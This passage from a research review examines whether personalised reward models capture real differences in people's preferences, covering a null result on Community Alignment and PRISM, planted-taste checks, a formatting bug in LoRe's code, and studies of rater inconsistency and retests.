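Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to the English-language choices of 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs of answers per person. They held back a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-back choices correctly, and the new model predicted 67.0%. Removing the personal terms changed the accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the shared weights accounted for the whole improvement.

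Training penalises large personal terms, which might have suppressed real differences between users, but removing the penalty did not change the result. Testing only the 37 users with at least 250 pairs each did not change it either. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a reward fitted to a randomly chosen other user did.

The researchers then tried adapting the model to new people by fitting its shared parts to 140 users, freezing those parts, and estimating only δ_u for each of 60 other users.

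| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With a personal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The personal term never helped. With five or ten pairs, it made results about a percentage point worse, probably because it fitted noise in the few choices available. These losses are roughly as large as the variation between the three runs, so the evidence that adaptation does harm is weak.

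### Planted tastes

A program might find no personal tastes because it can't detect them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten features of an answer and disliked others. All the users judged the same answers, and they disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one test, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own reward was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

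The second check used real PRISM answers. The researchers picked a direction in the embedding, made one group of users favour it and another group oppose it, and gave each user 15 pairs. Accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore contains enough data per user to reveal a preference of this kind.

Even the weakest planted taste in the results was very strong, at half the size of the typical difference between the embeddings of two whole answers. Each artificial user kept the same tastes on every prompt. The checks show that the method can find large, constant differences, but they did not include weaker tastes or tastes that change with the situation.

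### A fault in LoRe's code

While preparing the comparison with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. The language model's input therefore had brackets and quotation marks around every rejected answer. The program could identify the preferred answer from this punctuation in both the training and test data, with about 98% accuracy. When the researchers gave both answers the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

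They also found that the code used an internal part of the network instead of the layer that scores answers. They corrected both faults before comparing the methods. On Community Alignment, LoRe then predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only about 61% of the held-out ones, which suggests it had memorised the training pairs.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicated that the formatting fault had affected the published accuracies. The gains Bose and colleagues reported for new users therefore can't count as evidence of differences between people until someone repeats the tests on corrected data.

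### Reading the null result

Eldagla and colleagues claim only that their method recovered no reliable personal signal from these data with this representation of the answers. One possible explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, a shared reward fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a reward fitted to that other half. But two large random groups would have similar averages even if the people within each group disagreed.

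Accuracy can also miss real differences between people. Suppose one user prefers a certain answer 60% of the time and another prefers it 95% of the time. A shared reward that favours this answer predicts the same choices as two personal rewards, so it is equally accurate. Comparing likelihoods would reveal the difference in preference strength, because likelihood depends on the predicted probabilities.

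*PluriHarms* seems to conflict with this finding, because its personalised predictions were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Part of that gain could come from differences in how strict people are. It is easy to personalise predictions for someone who rates every prompt 20 points higher than average, but that constant cancels out when the person compares two answers, so the two findings are compatible.

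Context-dependent preferences could also produce the null result. Like LoRe's weights, δ_u can represent a rule such as Ben's only if the prompt reveals the situation and the basis rewards include the distinction. But the test on Community Alignment gives some evidence against tastes that last for a whole conversation. The researchers held out individual turns for testing, so other turns of the same conversation could remain in the training data, and the personal terms still didn't help.

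A shortage of data could plausibly explain the PRISM result, since the median user had only 15 test pairs. This explanation is less plausible for Community Alignment, although its 225 pairs may represent only about 75 choices, because one choice among four answers can yield three pairs. In Revelt and Train's survey of electricity customers, about ten earlier choices per person were enough to improve forecasts considerably. But the electricity suppliers in that survey differed on a few attributes that the researchers had chosen, while two chatbot answers can differ in many ways.

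The embedding may also leave out what people disagree about. Neither planted-taste check can rule this out, because both define a taste as a direction in the embedding. The checks show that the program can find such a direction, but not that real tastes correspond to one.

Ratings also depend on which answers people are offered. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that, in 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled in the usual way included none that expressed traditional values or none that emphasised economic and physical security. Someone who wanted such an answer could not show it. This could help explain the result for PRISM, whose answers came from ordinary sampling. It is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, because its creators asked a model to write four answers that reflected different values. In their tests, this prompt raised the average share of sets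 with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

The result is the strongest evidence against large differences in taste that hold on every prompt and that the embedding can represent, because the method found such differences when the researchers planted them. It provides little evidence about weaker tastes or rules that depend on the situation, and none of these tests measured how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

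### Similar prompts and different scores

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded ratings may not reflect a preference. It draws on Slovic's work on constructed preferences and on a 1964 study by Converse, in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

To look for similar behaviour in feedback data, they searched for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

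Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. An appendix to the paper repeats the count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold and gives 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The larger count may include pairs of different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM participants scored up to four answers to every opening prompt and had good reason to score them differently. The smaller count has the same problem to some extent. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers.

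In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven prompt pairs were not equivalent, because one prompt asked for something worse. Annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, by the definitions in the paper's appendix. The 240 "inconsistent" pairs include all of these cases, although the researchers expected this difference.

The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words.

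| Subject of the two prompts | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. The average for the reactor prompts fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, which independent noise is unlikely to produce. If the two requests are equivalent, the drop is a shared effect of wording. For the app, the averages barely differed, so large increases and large decreases must have roughly cancelled out. Either an interaction between person and wording or noise would produce this pattern.

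Nobody rated either wording twice, so the data cannot separate the two. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but an annotator could reasonably think that the phrase "ignoring alarms", which appears in only one of the reactor prompts, makes the request worse.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They assigned each pair to one of four categories. A *non-attitude* is a rating by someone who has no preference to report. A *constructed preference* depends on whichever considerations happen to be salient. A *measurement artifact* comes from misunderstanding or careless reading. The last category is a genuine preference that has not yet settled.

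The researchers found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 unsettled preference. They selected all 44 pairs for having scores at least 15 points apart, so these proportions don't estimate how common each type is in PRISM. They left out the people who scored a repeated answer the same way both times, so we can't tell whether 44 is a large or small share of the exact repeats.

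In the terms used here, a non-attitude is mostly choice noise, and a constructed preference is a form of within-person context dependence. But the researchers assigned the categories by reading the content, not by measuring how the ratings varied. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it, and they did the same for all 18 pairs with generic content. One participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because one could see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

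Context could explain some of the generic cases too. The pairs match on the prompt, the answer and the model, but not necessarily on the earlier conversation or the other answers on the screen. "You're welcome!" may deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice. The change in score for the reply about West, on the other hand, could be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same behaviour, so their categories do not separate context dependence from noise.

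After the opening turn in PRISM, participants scored two answers from the same model at once, so some of the exact repeats may have been identical answers shown side by side. A difference between the scores of two such answers would reflect how someone used the slider at a single moment, not changes over time.

Having each person rate both wordings of a request twice, as in the crossed design described earlier, would separate the effect of wording from noise. For routine quality checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the first rating and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

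### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. For each person, they calculated the variance of the ratings within a theme such as self-harm and divided it by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. They then drew samples of five annotators and took the majority view of whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

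The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a request for detailed instructions will have a high ratio, even if they would give the same scores next week.

Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases judgements towards leniency. The limits of the scale could produce some of this difference, because a strict rater who scores every serious prompt near 100 will have little variance within a theme. If leniency is a lasting trait, filtering also removes one side of a real disagreement between people.

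Ghafouri and colleagues report in the appendix that 17 labels changed when they kept only the annotators with low ratios, and 11 changed when they kept only those with high ratios. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Since keeping either half changes some labels, the changes do not show that the low-ratio annotators were right. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

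They also tried to predict the ratio from age, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics, and found almost no relationship. Of the remaining variance in PluriHarms, about 11% was between annotators, 51% was between themes, and 37% was interactions and noise combined. They conclude that inconsistency arises from interactions between annotators and particular subjects, but the largest share of this variance, the 51% between themes, is common to all annotators.

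### Objections to the non-attitude argument

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that better noise models could give each annotator and each item its own parameters. They reply that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that the tendency towards leniency does not look like ordinary noise. The first point is sound, but a model with separate terms for context and interaction could distinguish the two kinds of response if the data contained the right repeated ratings.

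Independent errors average out over many annotators. Averaging would not help with the reactor prompts, because a developer who used only one wording would get the same shift from most annotators.

Inattention, the simplest alternative explanation, probably doesn't account for all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and vary with the type of content. However, someone can pass an attention check and still lose interest when scoring greetings.

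They accept that running every check would be expensive, and propose small sets of repeats instead. They argue that human feedback remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as developers train on tasks with verifiable answers. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect the trained models.

### Planned retests

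Two recent studies asked people to judge the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored information about the user. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

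Participants preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The overall figure of 68% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 79% even if all 75 comparisons were independent.

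People's inconsistency on a retest like this limits how well any model can predict their choices. Suppose every disagreement was a full reversal and a person's two answers were independent given that person's usual probability of choosing each option. A model that knew these probabilities exactly would then be right between 68% and 80% of the time. Its accuracy would be 80% if people chose their favourite with the same probability on every pair, and 68% if they were certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest.

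If Community Alignment's annotators were about as consistent, personal terms could improve on the shared reward's 67% accuracy by much less than it seems. This makes noise more plausible as a partial explanation for the null result. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people and different kinds of answers. As in the kidney study, collecting one judgement per session also does not separate passing moods from noise.

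In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, which is a descriptive judgement rather than a preference. Each annotator saw three pairs again in reverse order after at least 12 other items.

| What annotators rated | Same score on repeat | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
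| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.33 |

No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Annotators repeated their own ratings most reliably when judging meaning, but they also agreed with one another least on it. This suggests that they differed in what they counted as similar meaning, though each applied a fairly steady standard during the session.

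The contrast with the 68% for preferences may come partly from the timing of the repeated ratings, as well as from the kind of judgement. Qiu and colleagues repeated items within a session, when people were more likely to remember their earlier ratings and their mood was less likely to have changed. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask the same annotators both how similar two answers are and which one they prefer, then repeat both questions after the same interval.
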